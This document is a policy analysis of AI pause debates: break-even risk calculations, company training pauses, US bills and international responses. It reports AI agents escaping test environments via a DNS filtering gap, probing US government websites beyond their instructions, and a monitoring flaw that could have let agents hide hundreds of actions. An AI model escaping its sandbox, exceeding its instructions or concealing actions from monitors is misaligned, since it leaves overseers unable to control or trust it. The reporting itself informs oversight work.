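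These figures assume that AI would end death. If it prevented a third of deaths, a simple count of lives would put the break-even for a one-year pause at about 0.23 percentage points at p = 10%, or 0.07 if it prevented a tenth. The break-even would be lower still if medical models kept running during the pause.

Counting future generations changes the answer far more. If 100 billion people will live after us provided we avoid extinction, and each counts as much as a person alive now, the one-year pause breaks even at about 0.05 points. With a trillion future people, the break-even point falls to about 0.005, and very long pauses become easy to justify.

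Other dangers of waiting count against a long pause. In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.7% a year, nearly as much as the death rate. If all of it meant extinction and AI would prevent it, the break-even at p = 10% would almost double, to 1.3 points. This danger also threatens future generations, so counting them no longer makes the harm from a long pause look small. But Alexander expected these problems to take a few generations to become critical, so a short pause would carry less risk than the even spread implies.

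Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has reached different conclusions about delay depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted future people and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building superintelligence would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of extinction was above roughly 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

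The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it doesn't show that anybody should refuse to wait a year. When Bostrom allowed for safety improving over time, the best plan in many cases was to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This plan is close to the surgical pause discussed in 2023, and far from both a 50-year halt and no pause at all.

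### Why the details seldom reach a mass audience

Grace (2026) provides some direct evidence that campaigners leave out details on purpose. In *Memo*, she plans a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse one statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then spread the word, perhaps by ringing bells across a city at 8 pm. She wants a simple statement partly to minimise "message drift". Grace debates permanent halts on LessWrong, but she chose to keep such questions out of her campaign's central message. This is one organiser's draft, though, and others may have different reasons.

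Low public interest probably matters too. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. That could explain why people would sign a one-sentence statement but skip a 35-minute essay such as Alexander's, though this is a guess.

Two other explanations are also guesses. Details may divide a coalition, since people who want a two-year pause and people who want a permanent ban can campaign together as long as the campaign doesn't specify a length. Alexander thought the 2023 letter was a compromise of this kind, which people signed to support one or another of the positions it combined. Editors may also find exit conditions dull, though nobody seems to have asked them.

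A pollster could measure whether details reduce support for a campaign. Half of a sample would hear about "a pause on advanced AI", and the other half about a two-year pause that ends early if China refuses to join. If the second version got as much support as the first, campaigners would have less reason to leave the details out.

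## What have companies and governments done in response?

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their work for days or weeks, but no government had made a company stop training frontier models. Presidents, prime ministers and company heads now routinely discussed slowing down. The rules had changed much less, and most of the changes applied to releasing models rather than training them. Development had barely slowed. Forecasters think Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

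### What the companies stopped

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What carried on | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the next models for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs, other research and products | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, announced 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | Until 1 October, when training resumed | ChatGPT and services for outside developers | An agent's escape from a test environment |
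| OpenAI, announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Work on the model | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time partly because of a commitment in its existing safety policy. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to hack at a level the policy calls "Critical". The policy committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out better safeguards, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

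The company gave its own account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. By 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to resume, and safety research had priority.

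The September incident was milder. An agent looking up information in a closed test environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The agent did this even though training had already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more alignment work.

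OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of their own test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut training off from the internet (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

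That gave the pause a condition for ending, but OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided when it had been met. Outsiders had reason to want a say, because a trial review earlier in the year had found flaws in OpenAI's internal system. The testing organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed their findings from the review on 22 October. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

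OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without slowing training. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than either pause did, because monitoring is ongoing, unlike a two-week pause. The company estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. With a fixed number of chips, 100 units of work would fall to about 83, the equivalent of losing two months a year. However, the extra computing power needed varies a great deal between jobs, only monitored work requires it, and OpenAI can buy more chips.

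Anthropic was slower to pause than OpenAI. In August it maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had also escaped from tests run by outside evaluators. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

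In November Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

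### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Lifland and the AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, by running their own computer model of AI progress with and without the delay. The median result was two to three days, though they think the true delay is a little longer.

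The figure is small because the calculation delays only one training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can still test ideas and improve their methods, so the run starts later but uses better methods. As a rough illustration, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is made up and doesn't come from the AI Futures model.

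By the same modelling, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would slow progress more than the six-week delay, because it applies to every new model and blocks the use that speeds up progress most. If the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

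All these numbers come from one group's model, and the range of possible results is wide. The ranking is easier to believe than the exact figures, because halting one activity does little if the others can make up for it. The calculation also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks could matter a great deal if the company used them to protect its next AI model from theft.

### Did public pressure cause the pauses?

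No company has given public pressure as its reason. Jacob Coxon's resignation cannot explain OpenAI's first pause, because he resigned three weeks after the company announced it. The break-in and the company's own policy are enough to explain it. Still, there was already some pressure. American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. More than 1,000 tech employees had also signed the July appeal for a coordinated slowdown.

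That appeal seems to have changed the words the companies use. OpenAI described its two-week pause as "pacing model development", and Forlini noticed that "pacing" echoed the public letter. Axios called it a "more anodyne term" that all the frontier companies had adopted, and pointed out that none of them was stopping.

The link to the public debate is closer in September. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause that rival companies would join. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this to resignations, the disclosures about agents and the viral warnings from former researchers. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to go slower, because it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

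Two weeks later OpenAI paused over an escape that it considered less serious than July's. Public scrutiny had perhaps made it more careful, but its models had also become more capable, so a small escape might have worried its engineers just as much without that scrutiny.

Amodei's second essay suggests that a frightened public could influence AI companies through the people they try to hire, even if nobody mentions the public pressure. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media. Researchers could check whether public fear has this influence by asking engineers who turned down job offers in the autumn why they did so.

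### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would do four main things:

- *Ban superintelligence permanently.* Besides systems that exceed human ability, the ban covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI that was worse than people at most tasks could therefore still be illegal.
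- *Pause the most advanced AI.* Development would stop until new federal safety rules were in place.
- *Create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.* It would write those rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes it as a Cabinet-level department.
- *Punish violations*, in some cases with up to 20 years in prison.

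The length of the pause would depend on the new department. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of the November 2002 law that created it, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A department that had to hire experts and write safety rules for a new technology would probably need longer. The president would also choose the department's head, who could end the pause early by issuing weak rules or, if they wanted a permanent halt, take years to write them.

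Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms might make the next Congress more receptive, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

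Three other proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous frontier models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Could it halt development? |
|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar | Yes. Advanced development stops at once and waits for the rules |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Only model by model; it sets no binding federal safety standards |
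| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | It could stop releases, since an advanced model would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican supporter) | It could slow development, since the government could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

The main difference is that the Sanders-Casar bill stops development by default, and officials have to act to restart it. Under the other three, companies can keep training until an official finds a problem, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay very little.

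Amodei's proposal, in the second essay, is close to these three. He wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if it puts the public at unacceptable risk. Such a law could stop training runs at the frontier company he heads, though he calls a general pause undesirable. Lifland supports giving the government this authority, but prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap would not require officials to judge how dangerous each model is.

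OpenAI has been less specific. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it promised detailed proposals for pacing "soon". On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

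### Trump rejects a slowdown but controls releases

OpenAI had just paused its own training when President Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump had already dismissed pacing as a conspiracy. He thought those asking for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", Condon reported.

Yet the Trump administration had already forced a company to withdraw frontier models, which no supporter of a pause had managed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the events. A June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict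 what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The controls show that the government can act within days when it wants to, but they did not require anyone to stop training. They also began before the July break-in and Coxon's resignation, so they were not a response to the autumn's calls for a slowdown. One weakness of governing AI this way is that outsiders cannot easily tell what the rules are. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in November to release information about the testing arrangement.

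Trump has accepted some of what the companies asked for. AI executives were due to meet him in Washington on 29 September, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

### Data centres and the midterms

Local governments have stopped more data centre construction than Congress has. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August 2025, after residents objected to a large project. In February 2026, New York state legislators proposed a halt of at least three years. According to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025.

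Residents who oppose data centers mostly object to the noise, the water use and the electricity bills. Few local campaigns are about the speed of AI development, but the delays they cause still matter for that speed because frontier companies want more chips than they have. A company that loses one site can often build in another county. A national halt of the kind Sanders proposed in March would prevent this, but Congress had not passed one two weeks after the midterms, when House Democrats were still urging it to.

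The evidence that AI mattered in those elections is stronger for candidates than for voters. The Associated Press described possible 2028 presidential candidates rushing to publish AI proposals in September. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. But neither party had a clear lead on AI in the polls, and a Democratic victory could have many causes. To know whether the pace of AI changed votes, a pollster would need to ask people who switched parties why they switched.

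Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, and Reuters reported that day that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres.

### Britain, China and the United Nations

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

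Public pressure is easier to see here than in the company pauses. In September, more than 70 parliamentarians had pressed Burnham to support safeguards, and PauseAI's marchers had gathered at Downing Street nine days before the announcement. He adopted the marchers' warning about losing control but not their demand for a pause. Business Quarter reported that he also indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September. Waiting for other countries poses little political risk for a government at home, and it leaves British companies free to carry on.

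China's ministries attacked Amodei's first essay, but when Xi Jinping met Trump in September, the two governments agreed to more modest steps, sharing information on AI dangers and coordinating on safety. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline would not require either country to slow AI development, and it could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. If the two rivals used it honestly for a few years, they might come to trust each other enough to allow inspections.

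In September, technology executives also urged the United Nations to act, according to Barrett. The UN's progress on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, suggests that this could take years. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Their experts have two more years to draft a text, and the governments have not yet decided whether it will be binding.
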